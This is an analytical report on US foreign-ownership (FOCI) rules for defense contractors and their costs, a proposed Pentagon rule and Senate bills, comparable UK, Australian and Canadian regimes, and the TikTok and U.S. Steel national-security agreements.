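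A comparison with American-owned contractors would help, but there is no public leak rate for either group. Even a complete list of leaks would have to be weighed against how much classified work each group does. Verstein writes that companies under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) perform 5 percent of all classified government projects, but the Pentagon report he cites counts cleared facilities, not projects. A facility might have one small contract or build most of a submarine's propulsion system. If companies under FOCI had 5 percent of the leaks, they would be doing better than average if they did 10 percent of the classified work, but much worse if they did 2 percent.

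BAE Systems Inc. and Leonardo DRS may also be unrepresentative, because they are large, can afford good security staff and have a great deal to lose. A small subsidiary with one part-time security officer might behave quite differently, and if it has no public shareholders, it may never publish anything about its agreement. Companies that lost their clearances or gave up classified work would be missing from any list of current contractors. Two companies that are still in business can show that an agreement is workable for a long time, but not how often agreements fail.

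## Costs, lost deals and recent reforms

Companies that gave up classified work because an agreement cost too much are as hard to find as companies that lost their clearances, so most of the evidence on cost comes from people who stayed in the business. Much of it consists of single cases.

### What a company pays

A director told Verstein that his $2 billion firm had to spend $30 million to make sure that one unclassified contract did not indirectly undermine its classified ones. If the $2 billion was annual revenue, the $30 million was 1.5 percent of a year's sales, but the $2 billion could also have been the firm's value. It is also unclear whether the $30 million was a one-time expense.

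A senior Defense Security Service official responded that breaking the rules would have cost the firm the whole $2 billion. That would be true only if almost all of the firm's business depended on its clearance. The response explains why a company would pay $30 million, but it does not show whether a cheaper separation would have worked as well.

Directors' fees are small by comparison, at least for a large company. At the five-figure fees that Verstein found typical, three outside directors would cost less than $300,000 a year. This would be negligible for the radar company, but a firm with revenue of $6 million would spend 2.5 percent of it on three directors paid $50,000 each. A candidate who already holds a clearance can ask for more, and one of Verstein's contacts put the premium at anywhere from $5,000 to $500,000.

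Losing economies of scale may cost more than paying the directors. The British group could probably add the radar company's staff to its own email and payroll systems for very little, but separate systems need their own equipment, licenses and technicians. Lawyers cited by Verstein also warn that the government may press a company to move sensitive unclassified products into its cleared subsidiary, which would put more of the business under the separation rules.

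Taxes can add to the cost. A 1990 article that Verstein cites warned that an owner under a proxy agreement or voting trust might lose the right to file a single tax return for its group of companies. Verstein also reports that companies once chose voting trusts partly for tax reasons that no longer apply, which helps explain why the trusts have almost disappeared.

The government may pay some of these costs, since contractors can raise their prices. Verstein adds that proxy holders might drop a profitable foreign customer for a trivial gain in security, because the government gets the benefit without directly paying for it. His argument relies on economic theory and interviews, and he does not compare what foreign-owned and American-owned companies charge.

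### Waiting for approval

Erin Estevez, a government contracts attorney, told the podcast GovCon Intelligence in 2026 that disclosure, review and negotiation "routinely" take six to 12 months for classified work. The company then needs more time to put the agreed measures in place. Estevez said DCSA had worked hard to keep the time near the lower end of her range. Her estimate is roughly consistent with the 204-day average that GAO reported in 2018, although that average included putting the plan into effect. A lawyer may see more than her share of difficult cases, so her range may be less representative than DCSA's own data.

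The same delay hurts some companies much more than others. The radar company can usually keep working during the talks, but a start-up with a foreign investor and no clearance cannot begin, and its customer may give the contract to a competitor without foreign owners. Slow approval therefore protects established contractors from some potential rivals, intentionally or not.

### Deals that change or never happen

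According to Verstein, merger agreements often commit the parties to seek a particular kind of FOCI mitigation and let them cancel the deal if the government demands more. Under such an agreement, a British group that wanted an SSA could cancel the purchase if DCSA insisted on a proxy agreement.

The rules can also affect mergers between companies that already have agreements. During merger talks in 2012, an industry official told Aviation Week that BAE Systems' executives would regard any threat to the company's SSA as a "deal breaker". BAE evidently valued the American business it could do under the agreement more than the merger.

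Managers sometimes use the rules to keep an unwelcome buyer out. In a 1986 lawsuit, the American ink maker Sun Chemical argued that if its Japanese competitor Dainippon raised its 4.9 percent stake in Sun, Sun's Kollsman business would lose its classified instrument work. Under the present rules, a slightly larger stake would not by itself cause a company to lose its clearance. If managers exaggerate the danger, shareholders may lose a good offer, and badly run companies become harder to take over.

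Verstein estimates that one lost deal, the Thomson-CSF bid for LTV's missile business, cost at least $65 million. But he bases that figure on a comparison with a losing American offer, and the eventual sale brought in only $10 million less cash than the French-led bid. He also concedes that Thomson-CSF might have offered more because it planned to share American secrets with France, in which case the United States was better off without the deal.

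He believes that "countless" other foreign bids never happen because buyers foresee the trouble. This is plausible, but he does not measure it. He reports roughly one new agreement a week, including simple board resolutions, so foreign buyers have clearly not given up. An owner that accepts an agreement presumably expects to make money despite the restrictions. But the total does not show how many others looked at the terms and bought a company in another industry.

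### Extending FOCI review to unclassified work

Until now, these costs have fallen mainly on companies that wanted classified contracts. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 required the Department of Defense to examine contractors without clearances too. In a statement that Mondaq reproduces, the act's congressional negotiators said they feared that Russia, China and their proxies would obtain sensitive technology through contractors. They wanted the department to know more about the ownership of all its suppliers.

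The department issued an internal instruction in May 2024 and proposed a contracting rule on May 7, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The rule would cover contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million but exempt most commercial products and services.

For a company without a clearance, the proposed definition of FOCI covers a foreign interest's power to direct the company in ways that could endanger national security or compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes". It also covers any influence that could harm the company's performance of the contract, so the government would still be concerned with foreign influence over how the company acts as well as with protecting sensitive information. Neither part of the definition depends on classified information. Unlike the industrial security manual, the rule makes clear that private foreign companies and individuals count as foreign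 interests.

Suppose a small American company wants a $6 million contract to make custom valves for Navy ships, and a Canadian fund owns 30 percent of it and can block its budget. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The company files Standard Form 328 and its beneficial owners' contact details in DCSA's online system. By bidding, it vouches that the information is current, accurate and complete.
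2. DCSA assesses the fund's influence and recommends what to do. Estevez says the plan allows it 25 working days.
3. The Navy office that needs the valves decides whether to accept the risk, require mitigation or, if no measure would be enough, refuse the award, as Bradley's *Unclassified Defense Contractors* explains.
4. If the office requires mitigation, the company must agree to the measures when it receives the contract and put them into effect within 90 calendar days.
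5. If a later change might bring the company or a subcontractor under FOCI, the company must report it within three business days. If DCSA then identifies a risk, the company has 10 business days to start carrying out its recommendations.

Contracting officers could not award, modify or extend a covered contract unless the online system listed the company as "eligible". The company would also have to check the status of every subcontractor with more than $5 million of the work. The existing exemption for allied owners would not help the Canadian fund, because it only removes the need for national interest determinations.

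The 90-day period would let the valve company start work before its protections were in place, whereas a new applicant for classified work must wait. That may be a reasonable compromise for less sensitive information, but the fund could learn a lot about the valves in that time.

The rule also does not specify whether companies without clearances would need board resolutions, proxy agreements or other measures (National Law Review, 2026). A company could pass a board resolution within 90 days, but it would struggle to recruit proxy holders and separate its computer systems in that time unless it had started before the award.

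Each customer would decide whether mitigation is necessary, so the Navy might require it from the valve company while the Army accepted the same owner without it. The military services once had a similar disagreement over a single company's SSA.

### How many companies the rule would reach

The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 entities, including 21,511 small businesses. An average of 3,774 companies a year won noncommercial awards above $5 million in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. The department multiplied that number by an assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per company.

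The result is much less precise than it looks, because the department gives no data to support either assumption. The department also seems to have left out the 7,548 bidders themselves, who would bring the total to 45,288. On the other hand, the total could be far too high, because many subcontractors work for several bidders or have subcontracts below $5 million. The small-business figure assumes that 57 percent of subcontractors and losing bidders are small, the same share as among winning bidders.

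Pillsbury, a law firm, calls the rule a nearly 20-fold expansion, referring to the number of companies covered. Most of them would presumably have no foreign influence that needed mitigating. About 5.3 percent of cleared facilities were under FOCI in the 2015 Pentagon report that Verstein cites. At that rate, DCSA would have about 2,000 more companies under FOCI. The true share could well be higher, since companies that never wanted a clearance had less reason to avoid foreign investors.

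The department's cost estimate leaves out mitigation, the most expensive part, because the department treats it as outside the scope of the rule. The department puts the burden of the form and the online system at about $8.1 million, and the cost of checking the information before each bid at about $169,000 a year. It does not expect a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses. That may be right for companies that only file a form, but the department cannot know whether it is right for companies that have to rearrange their boards.

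### The case for the rule and the objections

The department argues that foreign adversaries have used the gap in its oversight to obtain sensitive unclassified information, intellectual property and important technologies. It says the rule would give it an "unprecedented level of visibility" into who owns its suppliers. Estevez agrees that there is a gap, and says that outside classified work, officials learn about foreign ownership piecemeal, through CFIUS reviews, certain research programs and the terms of particular contracts.

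The department's notice does not describe a case of an adversary using the gap, but Congress's auditors have found at least one contractor that exploited it. *Grassley, Warren Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Improve Defense Contractor Transparency*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, describes a contractor that used an American shell company to pose as American-owned. The contractor sent restricted military data to a foreign manufacturer and supplied the Pentagon with defective parts. The case shows that unclassified work can create both of the dangers that mitigation agreements address. It is weaker evidence that the new form would have helped, because a company that lied about its owners might also lie on the form. A false certificate would at least give prosecutors another charge and give DCSA something to check against other records.

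The department had received 36 comments by July 2026. Government contract lawyers and procurement groups warned that the rule could delay purchases and that the commercial exemption was unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. The concern about delay is reasonable because DCSA already lacks the staff to inspect all the companies it oversees. If DCSA missed its 25-day target, even a company with no foreign owners might have to wait for its "eligible" status.

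The exemption for commercial products and services has a large exception. A senior official, whom the department has not yet chosen, could apply the rule to any commercial contract above $5 million that poses a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The department argues in its notice that the risk comes from who owns the company "and not necessarily what is being procured". The National Law Review expects officials to use the exception more often than its wording suggests, especially for software and information technology. It also notes that the rule includes no criteria for the decision and no way to appeal it. An AI firm therefore could not be sure of staying exempt, even if it sold the Pentagon the same model it sold to everyone else.

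### What Congress has done since

The department had not issued a final rule by early November 2026, according to Bradley. The department also had not decided how the rule would treat existing contracts. A company that had never filed the form might need a review before its customer could extend a contract.

Some senators want to go further. On June 1, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S.4648, *To improve transparency with respect to foreign influence on Department of Defense contractors* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would require every company bidding for defense work to identify its beneficial owners, whatever the size of the contract. It would also lower the threshold for FOCI disclosure and mitigation from $5 million to $500,000. The Pentagon declined to comment on the bill, according to Semafor's *Lawmakers push new foreign disclosure rules in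 defense contracting*.

A company with a $600,000 contract could disclose its owners at little cost, but changing its board would cost much more. Paying one outside director $50,000 a year would take more than 8 percent of the contract. Unless officials used much lighter measures, many small companies would probably have to buy out their foreign investors or stop bidding.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included the lower threshold in Section 820 of its fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill but left out S.4648's proposed change to the definition of a beneficial owner, according to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026). The committee's bill would also make one Pentagon office responsible for finding "adversarial capital" in the defense industry, including money that investors hide behind complicated ownership structures.

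The Senate has not passed that bill. A vote to begin debate failed in July, and the House passed its own version the same month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* indicates that negotiators were still working on a compromise in late November. If Congress does not enact one by January 3, 2027, both bills will expire and the next Congress will have to start again. The department could still finish its $5 million rule, because Section 847 is already law.

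## How the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada insulate foreign-owned defense firms

Congress may soon apply FOCI rules to many more American contractors. Britain and Australia also let foreign investors into important defense firms, but often on terms that look quite different from those of a proxy agreement.

The United Kingdom and Australia both define FOCI more broadly than DCSA does. DCSA's definition covers two harms, leaks and damage to classified contracts. The Australian Department of Defence's *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence (FOCI)* (2023) adds anything that could "otherwise be contrary to the interests of national security", and the British definition uses only that broader test. If an owner refused to fund the next generation of radar, British or Australian officials would therefore have a better basis than DCSA for calling the refusal a security problem, but they would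 still need some power to stop it.

### Clearing a British company

Suppose an American group buys a British company that makes radar software. The company needs a facility security clearance if its premises hold material classified secret or above, or allies' material classified confidential or above. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) requires a customer to sponsor the company, as in the United States. The ministry's Industry Security Assurance Centre decides whether to clear suppliers on defense contracts.

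The main safeguard against a foreign owner is a rule that at least half of the directors must be British nationals who live in the United Kingdom. Dual nationals usually qualify. If exactly half are British, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may require a British majority if the work concerns critical national infrastructure or the site needs to hold an especially large amount of classified material.

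On a board of six, the American group could therefore have three American directors, and a British chair would break any tie. But the rule does not require the British directors to be independent of the owner. The group could apparently fill all three British seats with executives from its own London office, who would depend on it for their careers. The centre could object, because it assesses whether the directors are acceptable. A special security agreement (SSA) would not leave this to the centre's judgment, because its outside directors can have no prior ties to the owner.

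One cleared British director must take responsibility for security, and a cleared British employee must manage it day to day. The company must report any foreign purchase that would raise a holding to 5 percent or more. It must also report a non-British appointee who could affect staffing on classified work, a kind of influence over the work that share registers would not reveal.

The centre repeats its checks when the ownership or the executive board changes. It is supposed to visit sites with top secret material every year and other cleared sites every two years. DCSA visits all companies under mitigation agreements every year. A British supplier can lose its contracts or its clearance after a serious breach, and individuals may face prosecution.

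In Britain, a government office also controls some visits that an American company's own security committee might handle. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, foreigners who need protected information or access to a restricted area must apply through the International Visits Control Office, normally 20 working days ahead. But one approval can cover unlimited visits for a year, and an American manager who came only to discuss the budget would apparently not need approval.

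### Special shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce

The British government tries to prevent foreign control of BAE Systems plc and Rolls-Royce. It holds one special share in each company, with a face value of £1. The share carries no vote and no claim on profits, but the company needs the government's written consent to change certain parts of its articles, the rules that govern it.

In January 1985, as the government prepared to sell its shares in British Aerospace, now BAE Systems, a minister told Parliament that the company's articles limited foreigners to 15 percent of the voting shares in total and required British directors (Hansard, 1985). By April 2002 the limit had risen to 49.5 percent and foreigners held 48.38 percent, according to BAE Systems' *Level of Foreign-held Shares* (2002). The government had agreed a month earlier to abolish the total limit, leaving a 15 percent cap on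 any one foreign holder or group acting together. Ministers could have vetoed these changes through the special share but chose not to.

BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) also include rules meant to cover foreigners who hold shares through someone else. A British company counts as foreign-controlled if at least a third of its directors are foreigners or usually follow foreigners' instructions, or if foreigners hold more than 30 percent of its votes. Even an informal understanding about the shares can count if both sides have made commitments. Such a rule might have covered a secret promise to return General Dyestuff to Farben, but not a manager's goodwill toward a former owner.

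The government has an additional power at Rolls-Royce, which makes nuclear propulsion for submarines. Under the articles of Rolls-Royce (2022), the company needs the government's consent to wind itself up, or to dispose of a quarter or more of either the submarine propulsion business or the whole group. The threshold is based on asset value, sale price and average profits. If the propulsion business had net assets of £400 million, selling a unit for £120 million would need consent. Selling one for £60 million probably would not, unless the unit earned a large share of the profits or the sale was part of a bigger deal. A series of small, unconnected sales could therefore go ahead without consent.

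This veto covers something that the standard American proxy agreement leaves to the owner. BAE's special share has no equivalent veto over sales.

Neither special share lets the government choose managers, order research or inspect how the company protects secrets. The shares also offer little guidance on restraining a foreign owner who already has control, since their purpose is to keep such an owner out. The US government now has its own special share, in U.S. Steel, which the next section covers.

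### Conditions on buying Cobham and Ultra

British ministers can approve a foreign buyer's purchase of a whole British defense company in return for legal undertakings. They did this twice for Advent International, an American private equity firm, both times under the Enterprise Act 2002. Newer deals can come under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which treats every supplier with a facility clearance as a critical supplier to government.

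Advent announced its bid for Cobham, best known for air-to-air refueling technology, in July 2019. The business secretary intervened in September and consulted on Advent's proposed undertakings from November 19 to December 17. She accepted them on December 20 with "non-material amendments", according to the UK government's *Cobham Advent Decision Notice* (2019). The UK government (2019) said the undertakings reduced the security risks "to an acceptable level", so she did not order a longer investigation by the competition authority.

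The Sunday Post reported that the terms included protecting sensitive government information and telling the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office in advance about any plan to sell the business. Advance notice gives officials time to find another buyer or start a new review, but it is weaker than the veto at Rolls-Royce.

Cobham, then owned by Advent, later made an offer for Ultra Electronics, another British defense company. During the review, the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, issued an order barring Ultra from giving Cobham any details of its work for the government (Kwarteng). If ministers later demanded stricter terms, those terms could not undo a disclosure made during the talks.

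Ministers accepted the final undertakings for the acquisition of Ultra Electronics on July 6, 2022. The undertakings created two new British companies, called SecureCos, to hold the sites that supplied sensitive capabilities, according to the UK government's *Update on the proposed acquisition of Ultra Electronics Holdings plc* (2022). The government would appoint a non-executive director to each SecureCo's board to protect national security and oversee any plan to sell or stop investing in those capabilities (Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy, 2022).

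At the SecureCos, the government picks its own director, whereas DCSA approves the owner's nominee, so the SecureCo director has less reason to please the owner. The director's role also explicitly covers disinvestment, so it would include a cut to future research even if no current contract required the work. But a lone director could easily be outvoted, and would have to rely on persuasion, reports to the government and the other undertakings.

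The Ultra terms also addressed a risk from the owner's government. Foreign ownership can reduce a government's freedom to use its own weapons even if the parent company steals no secrets and gives no orders. The United States controls exports of military technology under its International Traffic in Arms Regulations, and if technology covered by these rules got into Ultra's British products, Britain might need American permission to export them. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Proposed acquisition of Ultra Electronics by Cobham* (2022) required Advent to adopt a plan, approved by the British government, to keep these controls from applying to products that were not already subject to them.

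The public consultation on Ultra lasted only from June 23 to July 3, 2022, and ministers made few changes afterward. One change allowed three months to identify additional sensitive contracts as well as capabilities (Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy decision notice, 2022). Britain published the undertakings in both cases, so outsiders can read much of what the owner promised, which is rarely possible with American agreements.

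### Australia and Hanwha's stake in Austal

In Australia, the Department of Defence assesses companies that want to join the Defence Industry Security Program, while the treasurer decides on major foreign investments. A foreign investor in a defense company may have to satisfy both.

The Australian Department of Defence begins its review when a company applies for membership. The online form covers foreign ownership, officers, buildings, computer systems and cyber security (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). In an earlier declaration form, the department asked for a chart of the company's structure and said it might check answers with other bodies, such as the companies regulator. It is unconfirmed whether the department must approve each director of a foreign-owned member, or how often it inspects such members.

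The treasurer's role is clearer from the case of Austal, the shipbuilder whose American subsidiary pleaded guilty to fraud in 2024. That year Austal rejected a $1.02 billion takeover proposal from the South Korean group Hanwha because it doubted that regulators would approve the deal. Hanwha then built a smaller position, and by December 2025 it held 9.9 percent of Austal's shares and a cash-settled swap over another 9.9 percent, according to Austal (2025). Such a swap pays the holder as if it owned the shares but normally gives it no votes. The swap therefore already separated profit from control for half of Hanwha's position, which is what a proxy agreement tries to do.

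On December 12, 2025, Australia's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, let Hanwha raise its direct holding in Austal to 19.9 percent but no further. The foreign investment board had advised him not to object if there were conditions, and he had also consulted the Department of Defence (Australian Treasury (2025)). The conditions limit Hanwha's access to sensitive information and where it can be stored, and set "stringent criteria" for any Hanwha nominee to Austal's board, according to Capital Brief's *Treasurer approves Hanwha's increased shareholding in Austal*. CFIUS had already approved the larger stake in June.

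Hanwha keeps its profits and may get a voice on the board, so the closest American instrument is a security control agreement (SCA). Under an SCA, however, the contractor itself signs the agreement and runs a security committee. Smith reported in *Austal and Hanwha* that the Australian government had not told Austal the detailed conditions when it approved the stake. Unless Austal's directors have learned more since, they would find it hard to notice a breach, and enforcement must depend mostly on the government and on Hanwha itself.

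The owner's access may also matter to other foreign companies. Australia has chosen Austal to build some of its new Mogami-class warships, which Mitsubishi Heavy Industries designed. In *Hanwha wins Australian government approval to increase its stake in Austal*, Shephard Media expected Mitsubishi to be uneasy about the approval. Weak insulation could make a foreign partner reluctant to share its designs, even if Australia was satisfied with the owner.

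### Canada's Contract Security Program

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal purchasing department, runs the Contract Security Program. A contract has security requirements if it involves access to protected or classified Canadian information or sites, or to classified information from NATO or another country. Negotiations before the contract can also have security requirements, according to the department's *Chapter 2*.

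Only Canadian companies and their staff in Canada can get a Canadian clearance. A foreign supplier needs an equivalent clearance from its home country. A foreign-owned Canadian company can apply, but according to the law firm Fasken's *It was just a simple corporate restructure* (2023), the program may refuse to grant or renew its clearance because of foreign influence. A change of parent company could therefore threaten existing work as well as new bids.

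In Canada, not every contract with security requirements needs a foreign-ownership evaluation. Under Public Services and Procurement Canada's *PN 106R1*, this depends on the position of a third-party individual, firm or government. It is unconfirmed exactly which kinds of classified contract trigger the evaluation, or whether Canada requires independent directors when it finds a problem.

### The three systems compared

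| | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Need to hold secret material; later changes of owner or board; a takeover | Application to join the security program; a large foreign investment | A contract with security requirements, if a third party's position calls for an evaluation |
| Who decides | Ministry of Defence on clearance; ministers on takeovers | Department of Defence on membership; treasurer on investments | Contract Security Program |
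| Directors | At least half British residents with British nationality; government appointees at the SecureCos | Strict criteria for any Hanwha nominee | Unconfirmed |
| What the owner keeps | Shares, profits and apparently most ordinary control | In Hanwha's case, up to 19.9 percent of the shares, and possibly a board seat | Unconfirmed |
| How officials check compliance | Site visits every one or two years | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

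### Published evidence on results

The one relevant result Canada has published comes from a 2019 evaluation of its whole program. Public Services and Procurement Canada counted five security breaches over the period it studied and rated all of them low risk. The count covers every contractor, not just foreign-owned ones, and includes only detected breaches. In the United States, DCSA handled 815 violations in fiscal year 2025. The American program is much larger and probably counts lesser incidents, but the gap is wide enough that Canada's low number may partly reflect weak detection.

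The evaluation also recommended a new framework for managing risk, including "an approach to foreign ownership, control or influence" (Public Services and Procurement Canada). The evaluators evidently thought the existing approach needed work, despite the small number of breaches.

It is unconfirmed whether Britain or Australia has published audits of how well its measures work on foreign owners. British secrecy would make an outside study difficult. A cleared supplier is not allowed to tell the public that it has a clearance, and the Ministry of Defence may refuse one without telling the company why. A researcher could not readily list the foreign-owned companies with clearances, let alone compare their records with those of British-owned companies.

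### Whether proxy boards are necessary

Britain let the American firm Advent buy all of Ultra, and it appointed one director to the board of each SecureCo. Advent apparently kept control of the other seats, since the government would have little need for a director to watch for disinvestment if independent trustees already ran the company. British ministers judged that they could protect sensitive work without taking away the owner's votes. Nobody outside the government can tell whether they were right without evidence on the results.

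These cases are also limited as evidence against the American system, because none shows how Britain or Australia would treat a majority owner it trusted less, which is where a proxy agreement is most justified. Advent comes from the United States, Britain's closest ally, which treats some British owners in much the same way, as BAE's SSA shows. Hanwha has only a minority stake.

The allied measures suggest that governments can match the remedy to the danger. If officials mainly fear that an owner will sell or close a vital business, a veto like the one at Rolls-Royce would help more than a proxy agreement. If they fear leaks from a few sites, they could put those sites in a separate company, as Britain did with Ultra. These measures don't limit an owner's pressure on managers over hiring, budgets and research priorities as directly as a proxy board does.

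Another weakness of Britain's nationality rule is that it would not stop a British owner from misusing a British company, whereas independent directors or a veto over sales could restrain an owner of any nationality.

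## TikTok and U.S. Steel as tests outside classified work

DCSA can punish a defense contractor by taking away its classified work. It could not use that penalty against TikTok or U.S. Steel, so the government needed another way to make their foreign owners keep their promises. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign acquisitions, handled both cases. The government rejected the agreement that TikTok proposed in 2022 but signed one with U.S. Steel's Japanese buyer in 2025.

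### What TikTok offered

TikTok is a video app with about 170 million monthly users in the United States. Its parent, ByteDance, is a Cayman Islands company with large operations in China. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind the American service. TikTok challenged the order in court, and in February 2021 the two sides paused the case to negotiate.

The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, describes the last draft, which TikTok submitted in August 2022. It had four main parts:

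- A separate American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would run the service independently of ByteDance. The government would have to approve its key managers.
- ByteDance could see "protected" data, such as Americans' names and passwords, only under strict access rules. It could still receive public posts, certain listed types of data, and anything users had agreed to share.
- Oracle, an American software company, would store the data in the United States and inspect TikTok's source code, the instructions that programmers write. It would finish its first review within 180 days.
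- The government could order TikTok to suspend its American service if TikTok ran code that Oracle had not reviewed or broke the rules on protected data.

The draft resembled a special security agreement (SSA) because ByteDance would have kept its ownership while approved people guarded the sensitive parts of the business. But at the radar company, American engineers write the software and the agreement keeps the British group away from it. ByteDance wrote TikTok's software, so the American subsidiary would have had to use its owner's code and check it for hidden dangers.

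### Why the government refused

Officials' main objections were that some Americans' data would still go to China and that ByteDance's executives could still direct the American business. They predicted that the subsidiary's staff would not resist ByteDance's demands, even if the staff knew the Chinese government was behind them. The officials also doubted they could detect violations, so they would have had to trust ByteDance to comply.

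The US government had better evidence for its concerns about Chinese access to TikTok users' data than for its concerns about content manipulation. Former employees had disclosed that TikTok staff shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could open. The government conceded that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied partly on ByteDance's response to Chinese demands to censor content in other countries, and the court noted that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction.

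TikTok replied that it would anonymize the data and that Oracle could speed up its review with standard industry methods. It said no other CFIUS agreement had included a "unilateral remedy" as large as the power to suspend the service. The government answered that it could not use this power based on its own intelligence. Both triggers for suspension also required someone to notice a violation first. TikTok carried out some of its proposals anyway, including having the subsidiary and Oracle review updates from ByteDance's engineers.

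### The trouble with inspecting software

TikTok's own witnesses said that ByteDance would remain "completely in control of developing the Source Code". According to CBS News, TikTok's lawyers told the court that the platform had millions of lines of code, written by thousands of engineers over several years. They were arguing that a buyer could not rebuild it in time, but Oracle would have had to inspect the same code. If there were 5 million lines, Oracle would have had to check about 28,000 a day to finish in 180 days. Automated tools could do much of that work, but after long technical discussions with Oracle, the government still doubted that the review would be adequate.

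The first review would also go out of date as ByteDance's engineers changed the code. Oracle would need to examine each update and confirm that the program running on the servers came from the code it had approved. A bad update could do harm before anyone found it unless TikTok had to wait for approval every time, which would delay urgent repairs as well as ordinary improvements.

Even an inspector who fully understood TikTok's code might not be able to tell how the app chooses videos, because it ranks them with machine-learning models that learn from data what each user is likely to watch. The code shows how a model learns, but not necessarily what it has learned to favor. The inspector would also need to examine the training data and test what the app recommends to different kinds of users. If the app showed fewer videos critical of China, the inspector would still have to work out whether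 someone had arranged this or users watched those videos less.

The government argued that China could also exert influence through commercial features that no code review would catch. The court's opinion does not identify these features, but one may be "heating", in which TikTok promotes chosen videos for commercial or other reasons. If a ByteDance executive asked a colleague in America to promote a misleading video, the software would work as intended. The subsidiary had to approve such promotions in the United States, so the safeguard would depend on its staff recognizing the request as improper and refusing it. The radar company relies on its staff's judgment in the same way when a British engineer makes a pointed remark on an approved call.

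### How the courts treated the refusal

In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok's distribution in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold the American business. TikTok argued that its draft agreement would protect national security with less damage to free speech.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on December 6, 2024. It held that the two sides mainly disagreed over how much protection the draft agreement would give, which was a matter of judgment rather than fact. The court deferred to the government's judgment after officials had spent more than two years negotiating with TikTok and Oracle. The ruling therefore supports the government's right to refuse an agreement it does not trust, without finding that this one would have failed.

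On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, an unsigned opinion without dissents. The justices called Congress's concerns about data collection "well-supported" (Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*). Free Press, an advocacy group that opposed the law, complained in *The U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses Legitimate Free-Speech Concerns* that the justices had relied on data collection alone. If so, the Court did not have to decide whether China might manipulate the videos, or whether Oracle could have detected the manipulation.

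### The joint venture

TikTok briefly shut down its American service after the ruling. According to TechInformed, President Trump later declared a proposed sale a "qualified divestiture", the kind that satisfies the law. The deal closed on January 22, 2026.

Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each took 15 percent of the new American company, according to the memo that Fortune (2025) reported. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent and affiliates of its existing investors received 30.1 percent, so together they own half the company. Some of the affiliates are American, and there is no public sign that they vote with ByteDance, but investors who also own part of ByteDance have a reason to want it to prosper.

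TikTok's US company has seven directors, most of them American. BGR's *TikTok Sale Details Emerge* reported before the deal closed that ByteDance would control one seat. The chief executive and the security chief both came from TikTok, according to NTD's *TikTok US Deal Finalized*. Their experience should help them run the service, but they may also be inclined to keep working with former colleagues at ByteDance.

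Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the new company. The new company must retrain it on American users' data to keep the feed "free from outside manipulation", according to the memo quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Retraining changes what the models have learned, but it does not by itself replace the underlying code. It is unconfirmed whether ByteDance's engineers write the updates, or whether ByteDance could end the license in a dispute. If its engineers do write them, the new company faces much the same inspection problem that contributed to the failure of the 2022 draft, although ByteDance has far less power over the new company's managers.

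Oracle audits whether the company keeps its security promises. It is also one of the three managing investors, so reporting a serious violation could reduce the value of its own stake. DCSA would not accept an outside director with such a tie to the company. Oracle has a strong technical team and an interest in the company's reputation, but an auditor that owned no shares in the company would be easier to trust.

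### The special share in U.S. Steel

President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. That June, President Trump allowed it on the condition that the companies sign a security agreement and comply with it, according to the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*. The nearly $15 billion deal closed on June 18.

Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028, keep the company's headquarters in Pittsburgh, and give US citizens a majority of its board seats, according to SteelOrbis' *Nippon Steel and US Steel partnership completed* (2025). Like Britain's nationality rule, a citizenship requirement alone would not stop the owner from filling those seats with its executives who are US citizens.

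The government also received one special share, known as the "golden share", which carries no financial stake. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that the government does not normally take shares in companies it reviews. The security agreement itself is secret, as Weil, a law firm, notes. But U.S. Steel had to put the government's vetoes in its corporate charter, which it filed with securities regulators. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the clause, and its main vetoes are:

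| Decision that needs consent | Limits on the veto |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Ends in June 2027 for Granite City, Illinois, and June 2035 for other plants; temporary idling and events beyond the company's control are exempt |
| Reducing or delaying promised investment | Depends on the company getting permits promptly |
| Charging, on average, less than 85 percent of a market price index | Applies to spot sales over any six months |
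| Cutting employees' base pay | Ends in June 2030 |
| Buying an American competitor of the company or its suppliers | Covers only material acquisitions |
| Changing where it gets steel and raw materials | Covers only material changes; those meant to benefit the company or its customers are exempt |
| Moving the headquarters or changing the company's name | No end date |

These acts are void without written consent. Nippon wanted the government's powers to end after three or four years, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they would last forever, according to The Daily Upside. Under the dates in the charter, however, not every veto is permanent.

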